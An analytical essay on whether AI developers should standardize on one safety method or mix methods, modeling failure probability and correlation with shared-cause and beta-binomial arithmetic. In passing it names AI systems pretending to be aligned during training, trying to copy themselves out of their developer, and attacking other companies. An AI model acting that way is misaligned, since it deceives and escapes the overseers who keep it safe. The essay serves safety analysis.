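# One best safety method or several: how failure probability and failure correlation trade off across AI developers

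## The question and the quantities in it

A safety method is anything a developer of advanced AI does to try to keep its systems from causing serious harm, such as a training procedure, a set of tests before release, or a second system that monitors the first. No known method is guaranteed to work, and developers can see much of what their rivals do. This raises the question of whether the industry as a whole is safer if every developer uses the method that looks best or if different developers use different methods.

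In a simple example, five developers each choose a safety method, and experts rate method A a little above the alternatives. If all five adopt A, that is *standardization*. If they use different methods, that is a *mix*, whether each developer uses a different one (A, B, C, D and E) or two use A and three use B. Standardization gives everyone the better method but also the same weak points, so if A has an unnoticed flaw, all five developers have it at once.

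The number of developers is the same in both arrangements. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses the separate question of whether there should be fewer developers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

### What counts as a failure

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control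 of its developer or user.

As a working definition, a developer fails catastrophically if one of its systems causes an incident of this kind within a fixed period, say ten years. Many people who worry about AI have something much larger in mind, such as an irreversible loss of human control. The same arithmetic applies wherever the threshold is set, but the numbers that go into it change, since a billion-dollar accident is surely more likely than the end of human control.

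The threshold also affects how many failures make a disaster. By California's standard, one is enough by definition. The case that one failure is enough for a larger disaster usually rests on the argument that attack is easier than defense, because people are easy to kill and deaths can't be reversed. A hostile system that can design a pandemic has to succeed only once, so the four well-behaved systems at other companies would have to stop every attempt. On this view, it helps little if another developer built a safe system three months earlier.

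The opposing view is that one good developer could rescue the rest. It might find a way to align AI (get a system to pursue the goals its builders intend) that the others can copy, or produce evidence of danger convincing enough that governments step in. Both views could be right at different times. Rescue is more plausible while systems are weak than once they can design weapons that threaten everyone. Nobody has settled how strong attack is relative to defense, so "one failure is enough" is an assumption, though a reasonable one to start from when the harm is irreversible.

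### Two developers, four outcomes

Three quantities describe the industry. The number of developers is *n*, which is 5 in the example. The *failure probability*, *p*, is the chance that a given developer fails catastrophically over the period. The *failure correlation*, *ρ* (rho), measures how strongly two developers' failures tend to coincide. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if either both developers fail or neither does. The probability and correlation are p_S and ρ_S under standardization, and p_M and ρ_M under the mix. The difference between p_S and p_M is the *quality gap*.

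Correlation is most familiar from things like height and weight, which vary by degrees, but it also applies to catastrophic failures, which either happen or don't. If two developers each have a failure probability of p = 0.10, a number chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate, there are four possible outcomes: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails.

| Outcome | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
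|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| Only developer 1 fails | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Only developer 2 fails | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Neither fails | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.900 |

Every column adds up to 1. In each, developer 1 fails with probability 0.10 (the sum of the first two rows), and so does developer 2. The columns differ only in how often both developers fail together.

At ρ = 0 the two failures are *independent*: what happens to one developer carries no information about the other, and the chance that both fail is the product 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Correlation measures the excess over that product, scaled so that the largest possible excess counts as 1:

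ρ = (probability that both fail − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Rearranging the formula for ρ gives the probability that both fail as p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Credit risk researchers use the same measure for the tendency of two borrowers to default together, as in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026).

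It may be easier to think about ρ through *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that another has happened. If we learn that developer 1 has failed, the chance that developer 2 fails as well is p + (1 − p)ρ, a formula that *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios* also applies to defaulting firms. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, the chance rises from 0.10 to 0.55, so a correlation of 0.5 is a strong connection. If developer 1 instead gets through the period safely, the chance that developer 2 fails drops to 0.05.

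The *expected value* of a quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. For the two developers at p = 0.10, the expected number of failures is 2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.18 = 0.20 at ρ = 0 and 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 at ρ = 1. In general, the expected number of failures among n developers is n × p, regardless of the correlation. For five developers at p = 0.10, it is 0.5.

Some cautions about these quantities, since the later arithmetic leans on them:

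- Negative correlations exist but can't amount to much when failures are rare. With p = 0.10 the lowest possible ρ is about −0.11, the point at which the two developers never fail together. The range from 0 to 1 covers nearly everything of interest.
- Giving every developer the same p is a simplification, and with a mix it's a noticeable one. If one developer fails with probability 0.05 and another with 0.20, the correlation between them cannot exceed about 0.46, because the riskier developer must sometimes fail alone.
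- For more than two developers, p and ρ do not fix everything. Suppose p = 0.10, ρ = 0.5, and two developers have already failed. Under the rule in the *Moody's* model, a third then fails with probability 0.775. Suppose instead that half the time a single draw decides the fate of everyone, and the other half each developer has its own draw. Every pair still has a correlation of 0.5, but the third developer now fails with probability 0.92. A model of five developers therefore needs some further assumption about how failures bunch.

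The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. *Safety Cases* (2024), which is about how a developer could justify the claim that an AI system is safe, describes it as naive to model each of n subsystems as having its own independent chance of an unacceptable outcome. One reason is that a developer who catches one system trying to copy itself out of the company will watch the others more closely, which changes the chance that they fail later.

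### Why failures line up

A shared method can produce shared failures in several ways. The simplest is that the method doesn't work against some danger that all five developers face. Developers can also share a flawed training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers they like. If raters can't tell a true answer from a persuasive false one, every developer that trains this way rewards persuasive false answers. And if all five rely on the same test before release, a dangerous behavior that the test fails to bring out goes undetected at all five.

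None of this makes ρ_S equal to 1. Developers apply a method with different skill and to different models, and results can vary by chance even when the recipe is identical. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that two small models trained on the same data with the same safety training can be vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

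Nor does a mix bring ρ_M down to 0. Methods with different names can have the same holes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, set seven alignment methods against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They judged RLHF open to five of the seven:

- very large or sudden gains in capability
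- systems that pretend early in training to be aligned
- broad misbehavior that emerges after training on a narrow bad task
- tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- alignment training that carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

All five also apply to RLAIF, which replaces much of the human feedback with an AI's, and to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Splitting the industry among these three methods would leave much of the correlation in place. Other pairs overlap far less. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, shares only the last item with representation engineering, which edits a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning about the methods, not by experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. It still makes the useful point that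 a mix should be judged by how different its methods' failure modes are.

Some causes lie outside the safety method altogether. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that they tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. The suggested reasons are overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. (A correlation across forecasting questions is not ρ, which concerns whether whole developers fail. The causes could still carry over.)

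*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, adds causes from the wider world and sorts them by mechanism. Many companies may depend on one supplier or tool, so that a single bug affects them all. An outside event may hit otherwise separate companies at once. Or the companies' systems may interact, so that a problem in one spreads to others. For five AI developers, a break-in through software they all use would be an example of the first mechanism, and a runaway system at one company attacking another company would be an example of the third. Using different safety methods would do little to prevent either.

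The homogeneity argument, an early argument about the arrival of advanced AI, takes this much further. Training the first very capable system will probably cost far more than running it, so its owner will deploy many copies, and most other organizations will rent one instead of training their own. Those that do train their own (a state that distrusts foreign AI, for instance) can't afford a failed run, so the cautious choice is to copy what has already worked, including the safety method. Once developers use AI to help build and align the next generation, later systems inherit these similarities. If all this is right, at almost any time either nearly all systems will be aligned or nearly none will, and ρ will be close to 1 even if nobody decides to standardize.

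Critics of the argument ask what will be homogeneous. Developers seem likely to use similar algorithms, but they adapt their models to different uses with different data, and alignment may depend on that later training. Defenders reply that later training mostly determines which task an already general system does, and leaves its goals unchanged. A second objection, which looks harder to answer, is that a latecomer in a hurry can copy the work that makes a system useful and skimp on the safety work, if the two are separable. Defenders expect latecomers to copy the safety method too, because every developer wants a system that does what it should and copying is the easiest way to get one. That is plausible when the safety method takes few resources, and much less so when it takes many.

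The homogeneity argument matters to the choice between standardization and a mix because it applies to ρ_M as well as ρ_S. If both are near 1 whatever the developers do, the choice of methods barely changes the correlation.

### Which outcome to minimize

Common sense supports both using several safety methods and sharing one. If every developer relies on the same method and it fails, there may be no developer left whose systems are safe. But five different methods can go wrong in five different ways, which is why some people think it is lucky that the big laboratories build AI in such similar ways.

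The advice to diversify is most convincing when several safeguards protect one system. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. In that setting, harm occurs only when every safeguard fails. But five developers each have their own systems, and any one developer can do harm even if the other four behave perfectly.

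The answer depends on which outcome one is trying to avoid. The *any-failure probability*, U, is the chance that at least one of the n developers fails. It is the main criterion here, and the right one to minimize if a single failure is enough for disaster. A several-failures criterion uses the chance that some larger number fail, for example three or more of the five. The *all-failure probability* is the chance that every developer fails. These last two suit a world in which the remaining developers can contain the damage, or in which society could withstand one catastrophe but not three at once. Damage functions, which turn the number of failures into an amount of harm, cover the cases in between.

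## Why shared failures lower the chance that at least one developer fails

For two developers, the any-failure probability U comes straight from the four outcomes. Adding the two failure probabilities gives 2p, but that sum counts the outcome in which both fail twice, so one copy has to come off. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p), which leaves

U = 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p)

The correlation ρ appears only in the last term, which is subtracted. Unless failure is impossible or certain, p(1 − p) is positive, so U falls linearly as ρ rises. At p = 0.10, U is 0.19 when ρ = 0, 0.145 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.10 when ρ = 1.

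Correlation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by concentrating the same number of failures in fewer industries. Imagine 1,000 industries with two developers each, followed over the same ten years. At p = 0.10, about 200 of the 2,000 developers fail, whatever the correlation. If failures are independent, both developers fail in 10 industries and exactly one fails in 180, so 190 industries have a catastrophe. At ρ = 1, the 200 failures come in pairs, so only 100 industries have a catastrophe. By this criterion, two failures in one industry are no worse than one.

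The counting works for any number of developers. The expected number of failures is np, and it must equal U multiplied by the average number of failures in the cases where there is at least one. Hence

U = np / (average number of failures, given at least one)

If p stays fixed, U falls exactly when failures bunch more tightly.

### The lowest and highest possible values

U can never be below p, because whenever developer 1 fails, at least one developer has failed. If the developers differ in quality, the floor is the failure probability of the riskiest one. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives the two-event formula for unequal probabilities:

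U = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.20, U is 0.24 if the failures are independent and 0.20 at the highest correlation those two probabilities allow. So U can't be lower than the failure probability of the worst method in the mix, however correlated the failures are.

U also cannot exceed np, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*). U equals np only if no two developers ever fail in the same period, which requires np to be at most 1 and their failures to be slightly negatively correlated.

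If five developers each fail with probability p = 0.10, the chance that at least one fails is between 0.10 and 0.50, depending on how their failures are correlated. Independent failures give 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, most of the way to the maximum. At p = 0.01, independence gives 0.049, and the maximum is 0.05. Rare independent failures hardly ever coincide, so negative correlation can raise the chance only slightly, while positive correlation can lower it a lot.

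Negative correlation pushes U toward its upper limit, np, but we can only tell how correlation affects U if p stays the same. Suppose five developers would each fail independently with probability 0.10, except that governments shut everyone down after the first catastrophe. At most one developer can then fail, so U equals np exactly. The shutdown leaves U at 0.41 but lowers p to about 0.082, because some developers are closed before they would have failed, and this reduces np from 0.50 to 0.41.

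### The shared-cause model

For three or more developers, the simplest assumption about how failures bunch is the *shared-cause model*. With probability ρ, one draw decides the fate of all n developers. With probability 1 − ρ, each developer gets its own draw. Every draw comes up "failure" with probability p, so each developer's failure probability is p either way. The chance of at least one failure is

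U = ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The first term covers the case where the shared draw is a failure. The second covers the case where the developers succeed or fail independently. In that case, (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of them fails, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does.

The ρ in this model is the failure correlation defined earlier, because two given developers both fail with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which equals the earlier expression p² + ρp(1 − p). Setting n = 2 gives the earlier two-developer formula.

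Statisticians call the model the correlated binomial distribution. Bennett and Wang (2022), in *An expectation-maximization algorithm for estimating the parameters of the correlated binomial distribution*, credit it to a 1995 paper by Luceño and fit it to data on how many of the six soybean plants in each of 20 plots a breeder selected. The breeder selected all six in three plots, whereas independence would predict about one such plot. An excess of unanimous outcomes like this counts as evidence of correlation in the model, and the fitted ρ is about 0.09. (Their printed formula omits the factor ρ on the shared term, but their code includes it.)

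Nuclear engineers use a similar model, called the beta factor model. A handbook on assessing power plant incidents from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes it as splitting a component's failures into a fraction β that disables the whole group at once and a remainder that affects one component at a time. According to the handbook, plant operators have mostly moved on to more detailed models, but this one is still useful when there is little or no information about common causes. Such information is similarly scarce for AI developers. However, both models are crude, and neither can represent a flaw that tends to affect three developers out of five.

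Two properties of the shared-cause formula settle the comparison between standardization and a mix.

- U rises with p. A higher failure probability makes both the shared draw and the separate draws more dangerous.
- U falls with ρ. Raising ρ replaces some of the separate-draws case, where the chance of a failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with the shared-draw case, where it is only p. With two or more developers, p is the smaller number.

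So if standardization has the lower failure probability and the higher failure correlation, both differences reduce the chance that at least one developer fails. The mix could do better only if sharing a method made failures *less* correlated than using different ones. For example, suppose five developers could use either a mix with p_M = 0.10 and ρ_M = 0.1 or a common method that is barely better, with p_S = 0.095. Standardization would be worse only if ρ_S were below about 0.05.

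The effect of correlation also grows with the number of developers. At p = 0.10 the model gives these values of U:

| Developers | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0.596 | 0.210 |
| 20 | 0.801 | 0.256 |

Adding a developer raises the chance that at least one fails by much less when failures are highly correlated than when they are nearly independent, because the new developer would mostly fail in cases where the others fail too.

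### Five developers with a better common method

Suppose that the common method halves each developer's failure probability, from 0.10 to 0.05, and that sharing it raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.8. These numbers are for illustration and don't come from any measurement. Under standardization,

U = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.040 + 0.045 = 0.085

and under the mix,

U = 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.90⁵) ≈ 0.010 + 0.369 = 0.379

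Standardization cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe by more than three quarters. The exact form of the model hardly matters here, since a beta factor calculation with β = 0.8 gives 0.087 for the standardized industry. In this example the common method would have the lower U even if sharing it produced no correlation, because five independent developers at p = 0.05 have a U of only 0.226.

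How much of the gain comes from the better method, and how much from the correlation? Changing one at a time gives four values of U:

| | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.10 | 0.379 | 0.162 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.209 | 0.085 |

The total gain is 0.293. If quality improves first, it accounts for 0.170 and correlation for the remaining 0.123. If correlation rises first, it accounts for 0.217 and quality for only 0.077. The split depends on the order because the first change leaves less risk for the second to remove. Neither order is more correct, and averaging them gives about 0.123 for quality and 0.170 for correlation. The proportional effects vary less with order. Halving p multiplies U by 0.53 to 0.55, and raising ρ multiplies it by 0.41 to 0.43.

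On these numbers, correlation improves U somewhat more than a method twice as safe does. But the better method cuts the expected number of failures from 0.50 to 0.25, while correlation only concentrates the same expected number in fewer periods. A period with any failure has 1.3 of them on average under the mix and 2.9 under standardization. The chance that all five developers fail also rises, from about 1% to 4%. For someone who thinks two catastrophes are twice as bad as one, only the gain from the better method counts.

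### Chains and backups

Engineers usually treat correlated failures as bad, and they are right to do so for backups, such as the ten safeguards that Dung and Mai consider. Suppose a plant has three backup generators, any one of which can keep it safe, and each fails with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 8,000 trials. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 200 trials. The common cause makes the backup system about 40 times as likely to fail, even though each generator is as reliable as before.

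Reliability engineers call a system *series* if every component has to work, as in a chain, and *parallel* if one working component is enough. Five developers form a series system if a failure by any one of them counts as a failure overall, even though five companies doing similar work look more like a set of backups. Much of the intuition in favor of a mix of safety methods probably comes from picturing a parallel system.

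In *STK3405*, a set of University of Oslo lecture notes, Huseby and Dahl prove the general result for *associated* components. Components are associated, roughly, if learning that some of them work never makes the others less likely to work. For developers, association implies that the chance that everyone gets through safely is at least the chance that developer 1 does, multiplied by the chance that all the rest do. Repeating this step for the remaining developers shows that everyone gets through with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. So U is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, its value under independence. The same steps applied to failures show that the chance that all n developers fail is at least pⁿ. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the reliability of a system that needs every component to work, and overestimate the reliability of a system that needs only one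 working component.

*Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) shows that, for two components, wrongly assuming independence always produces opposite errors in the chance of at least one failure and the chance of two. As noted at the start of this section, these chances add up to 2p, so one can fall only if the other rises. Torrado (2026) proves the equivalent for any number of components in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*. The chances of at least one failure, at least two, and so on up to n always add up to np, so no pattern of dependence can lower all of them. For five developers at p = 0.10, going from independence to ρ = 0.8 in the shared-cause model lowers the chance of at least one failure by about 0.25 and raises the sum of the other four chances by the same amount.

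Li's paper has an example with a correlation from real AI systems. It concerns security software in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The process fails if either stage does, so it is a chain of two links. Across six open models and two data sets, the average correlation between failures at the two stages was 0.298. Li puts this figure into the two-event formula with a failure probability of 0.05 per stage:

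| | Independent | ρ = 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stage fails | 0.0975 | 0.0833 |
| Both stages fail | 0.0025 | 0.0167 |

The chance of at least one failure is 15% lower than if failures were independent, and the chance of both failing is 6.7 times higher. The correlation was measured, but the other figures are calculated, and Li didn't test a system in which one stage backs up the other.

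To find the source of the correlation, Li also paired one model's first stage with a different model's second stage on the same traffic. The failures were about as correlated as when one model did both jobs, because some traffic is hard for any model to handle. Two stages of a traffic classifier are very different from two AI developers, but the finding is another reason to expect ρ_M to be above zero, since some alignment problems may be hard for every method. A positive ρ_M would lower U for the mix too, so standardization would gain less from correlation.

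### The argument that sameness is lucky

The same arithmetic underlies the view that it is lucky the big laboratories build AI in such similar ways. They all use deep learning with much the same network architecture and a similar training objective, train on text from across the internet, and sell a similar product, a chatbot for the public. If four laboratories used four different approaches, humanity would be in trouble if any of the four were dangerous enough, whereas a shared approach leaves only one that could be.

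If any given approach has a 10% chance of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one of four laboratories fails (U) is 0.10 when they share one approach and 0.34 when their approaches are independent. The first figure assumes that a shared approach fails at all four laboratories or at none, which is a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, U is 0.22, so sharing an approach still lowers U, but by less.

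A laboratory that uses unusual methods therefore deserves more worry than its size would suggest. Suppose that, in the shared-cause model, four developers have p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.8. A fifth developer that does what the others do adds 0.013 to U. If its failures are instead independent of theirs, it adds 0.085, more than six times as much. The independent developer would need a failure probability of about 0.015 to add as little risk as one that does what the others do. By the same logic, secrecy between laboratories adds risk because it lets their methods drift apart.

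Developers can share an approach to building AI without sharing a safety method, and the more the shared approach already correlates their failures, the less a shared safety method can lower U. If common architecture and data already produce a correlation of 0.6, five developers at p = 0.10 have a U of 0.224 before they share a safety method. Sharing one as well, and so raising the correlation to 0.8, lowers U to 0.162. That is a much smaller reduction than the drop from 0.379 to 0.162 that would follow from a starting correlation of 0.1.

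The bigger gap in the argument is its assumption that sharing an approach leaves p unchanged. The laboratories converged on the approach that made capable and profitable systems, and it may not be as safe as the alternatives. If the shared approach has a 40% chance of being catastrophic while four separate ones would have had 10% each, U is 0.40 with sharing and 0.34 without, so sharing raises U even with perfect correlation.

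The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. People who think the sameness is lucky also argue that it leaves safety researchers with only one kind of system to study. Research into how one laboratory's models work internally is more likely to apply to another's if both have the same architecture. This argument implies that sharing lowers p, and if they are right, the case for sameness is stronger than the argument from correlation alone.

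## How much worse a common method can be and still lower that chance

A method that every developer can accept may be worse than the methods they would have chosen themselves. It might be a compromise, or the only one the smallest developer can afford. In that case p_S is higher than p_M, and the worse method raises U, the chance that at least one developer fails, while the extra correlation lowers it.

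The largest quality gap that standardization can make up for is the one in the case most favorable to it, where the standard is fully correlated and the mix is independent. At ρ_S = 1 the developers all fail or none does, so U is simply p_S. The independent mix has a U of 1 − (1 − p_M)ⁿ. Standardization therefore wins as long as

p_S < 1 − (1 − p_M)ⁿ

The right-hand side is a ceiling on how risky the common method can be:

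| Developers | p_M = 0.01 | p_M = 0.10 | p_M = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

With five developers and p_M = 0.10, a common method could be four times as likely to fail at each developer as the methods in a mix and still leave U no higher. This large margin depends entirely on counting five catastrophes as no worse than one. At the upper limit of the margin, the expected number of failures is about 2.0 under the common method and 0.5 under the mix.

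The ceiling is close to n times p_M when failures are rare, because they hardly ever coincide, but it is a smaller multiple of p_M when failures are common.

Failures in a mix are unlikely to be fully independent, and any correlation between them lowers the ceiling, which always equals the mix's U. For five developers at p_M = 0.10 in the shared-cause model (where one draw sometimes determines the outcome for all developers), the ceiling is 0.38 at ρ_M = 0.1, 0.32 at ρ_M = 0.3 and 0.22 at ρ_M = 0.6. At ρ_M = 1 it is 0.10, so a worse common method can't lower U.

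### The break-even correlation

Full correlation is also unrealistic, so the more useful question is how much correlation a worse standard needs. In the shared-cause model, the standard's U can be written as

U_S = [1 − (1 − p_S)ⁿ] − ρ_S × [1 − (1 − p_S)ⁿ − p_S]

The first bracket is what U would be if the developers used the common method but failed independently. The second is the most that correlation could take off. Setting U_S equal to U_M and solving for ρ_S gives the *break-even correlation*:

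break-even ρ_S = [1 − (1 − p_S)ⁿ − U_M] / [1 − (1 − p_S)ⁿ − p_S]

The numerator is how much the worse method raises U when failures are independent, and the denominator is the most that correlation could lower it. Suppose five developers would have p_M = 0.10 and independent failures under the mix, so that U_M is 0.410, and the common method has p_S = 0.15. If the five failed independently at 0.15, U would be 0.556, which is 0.147 above U_M. Full correlation would lower U to 0.15, a reduction of 0.406. The common method breaks even when correlation provides 0.147/0.406 of that reduction, which happens at ρ_S = 0.36.

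The same calculation for other values, still with n = 5 and p_M = 0.10, gives these break-even correlations:

| p_S | ρ_M = 0 | ρ_M = 0.3 | ρ_M = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.97 | none |

A common method that is twice as risky as a mix of methods needs a failure correlation of only 0.56 to do better than the mix if the mix's failures are independent, but 0.95 if they have a correlation of 0.6. A common method three times as risky can't do better than the mix with a correlation of 0.6, whatever its own correlation. So how much riskier the common method can be depends at least as much on the mix's correlation, ρ_M, as on its own, ρ_S.

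The example of five developers with ρ_M = 0.1 and ρ_S = 0.8 assumed a common method twice as safe as the mix. With those correlations, standardization would keep its advantage even if the common method were worse than the mix, as long as p_S stayed below about 0.27. If ρ_M were 0.6, the limit would be about 0.14.

The break-even correlation falls as the number of developers grows. With p_M = 0.10, p_S = 0.15 and an independent mix, the break-even correlation is 0.69 for two developers, 0.36 for five and 0.23 for ten. Correlation can make at most two failures coincide when there are two developers, but many more when there are ten.

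There is a shortcut for rare failures. If p is small, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is close to np, and the shared-cause formula reduces to

U ≈ p × [n − (n − 1)ρ]

The bracket works like an effective number of developers. Five developers with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much risk as 4.6 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.8 carry about as much as 1.8. The common method's failure probability can therefore be up to about 4.6/1.8 ≈ 2.6 times the mix's and still lower the overall risk. The exact answer at p_M = 0.10 was 2.7 times, so the approximation is fairly close even there. It is useful because it needs only the ratio of the two failure probabilities, and nobody has a good estimate of either one alone.

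### The same pairwise correlation can give a different U

All of these break-even values assume the shared-cause model. This assumption doesn't matter for two developers, because p and ρ determine U exactly. With three or more developers, p and ρ don't fully determine U, so a different model could give different break-even values.

Li proves this with an example. Three events each have a probability of 0.5, and any two of them happen together with probability 0.27, so each pair has a correlation of 0.08. Two quite different patterns fit these numbers:

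- No event happens with probability 0.27, exactly two happen with probability 0.69, and all three with probability 0.04. The chance of at least one is 0.73.
- No event happens with probability 0.04, exactly one happens with probability 0.69, and all three with probability 0.27. The chance of at least one is 0.96.

If the events were independent, U would be 0.875, which lies between the two values. So a positive correlation between every pair doesn't guarantee that U is below its value under independence. That guarantee requires association, the stronger property that Huseby and Dahl use.

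With three developers, U is the sum of the three failure probabilities, minus the three probabilities that a given pair fails, plus the probability that all three fail. The individual failure probabilities and pairwise correlations determine every term except the last. At p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.2, the last term can range from 0 to 0.028, so by Li's formula U can range from 0.216 to 0.244.

With five developers, U can vary more for a given p and ρ. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) describes every pattern of defaults that a given p and ρ allow among interchangeable borrowers. Each is a blend of simple patterns in which the number of defaults takes at most three different values, so checking the simple patterns is enough to find the highest and lowest possible U.

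The result follows from counting failures across 1,000 industries of five developers, again with p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.2. There are 500 failures in total. Each industry has ten possible pairs of developers, and a given pair fails together with probability 0.028, so there are also 280 pairs in which both developers fail.

An industry in which all five fail contains ten failing pairs. So 28 such industries account for all 280 pairs but only 140 of the 500 failures. The other 360 failures each happen alone in an industry, so 388 industries have a catastrophe. Alternatively, 220 industries could have two failures each and 20 could have three. That also makes 500 failures and 280 pairs, but only 240 industries have a catastrophe.

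U can therefore vary widely, from 0.24 to 0.388, with the same p and ρ, though neither extreme is realistic (in the second pattern, no developer ever fails alone). With these five developers, U could exceed 0.41, its value for independent failures, at any pairwise correlation below about 0.14.

Lenders have the same problem on a larger scale. In one example from Fontana and colleagues, 100 borrowers each default with probability 1.7%, and their defaults have a correlation of one sixth. With these figures, the number of defaults a lender should prepare for, at 99% confidence, could be anywhere from 2 to 55.

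### A failure rate that varies between industries

In the shared-cause model, all the correlation comes from occasions when a single draw decides the outcome for every developer. The *beta-binomial model* produces correlation more gradually, by varying the failure rate between industries. Each industry has its own randomly drawn rate, and its developers fail independently at that rate, so failures cluster in industries with high rates.

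The failure rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) shows that p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). If p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.2, then α = 0.4 and β = 3.6, and the failure rate is below 1% in about 29% of industries and above 30% in about 9% of them.

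The model has a convenient formula for what one developer's safety implies about the next. If j developers have come through safely and none has failed, the next one fails with probability

p(1 − ρ) / (1 + (j − 1)ρ)

This gives 0.100, 0.080, 0.067, 0.057 and 0.050 for the five developers in turn. The chance that all five are safe is 0.900 × 0.920 × 0.933 × 0.943 × 0.950 ≈ 0.692, so U is about 0.308.

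In the shared-cause model the corresponding sequence is 0.100, 0.080, 0.078, 0.076 and 0.074. The first two numbers match those in the earlier sequence because p and ρ are the same. After that, each additional safe developer barely lowers the next one's failure probability, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from separate draws. U is about 0.348.

The table below shows how many industries out of 1,000 have each number of failures under each of the four patterns. Every column has p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.2, and some don't add up to exactly 1,000 because of rounding.

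| Failures | Lowest U | Beta-binomial | Shared-cause | Highest U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 760 | 692 | 652 | 612 |
| 1 | 0 | 182 | 262 | 360 |
| 2 | 220 | 77 | 58 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 28 |
| At least one | 240 | 308 | 348 | 388 |

The shared-cause model has the higher all-failure probability, 0.020 against 0.003. It also has the higher U, even though bunching normally lowers U, because the correlation is fixed and a few total failures account for most of it, which leaves the other failures scattered.

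Statisticians have long used the beta-binomial model for things that fail in groups. Hisakado and colleagues mention its use for litters of animals exposed to a toxic compound and for storage systems in which several nodes fail at once. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed it for programs that exist in several versions, which is a fairly close analogy to a mix of safety methods.

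That doesn't make it the right model for AI developers. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) points out that the model rests on two assumptions that data on a finite group can't verify: that the group could be part of an infinite sequence of similar members, and that the hidden rate follows a beta distribution.

### A better and more correlated standard that loses

In the shared-cause model, a standard with a lower failure probability and a higher correlation than the mix always has the lower U. This is not always true if the standard and the mix can follow different patterns.

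Suppose the standard follows the shared-cause model with p_S = 0.099 and ρ_S = 0.3. This could describe a method with one flaw that, when it matters, affects everybody. Suppose the mix follows the beta-binomial model with p_M = 0.10 and ρ_M = 0.2. For five developers,

U_S = 0.3 × 0.099 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.901⁵) ≈ 0.314

while U_M is about 0.308. The standard is slightly safer for each developer and its failures are more correlated, and yet it is more likely to produce at least one catastrophe.

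The difference is only 0.006, and I wouldn't want anyone to choose a policy on the strength of it.

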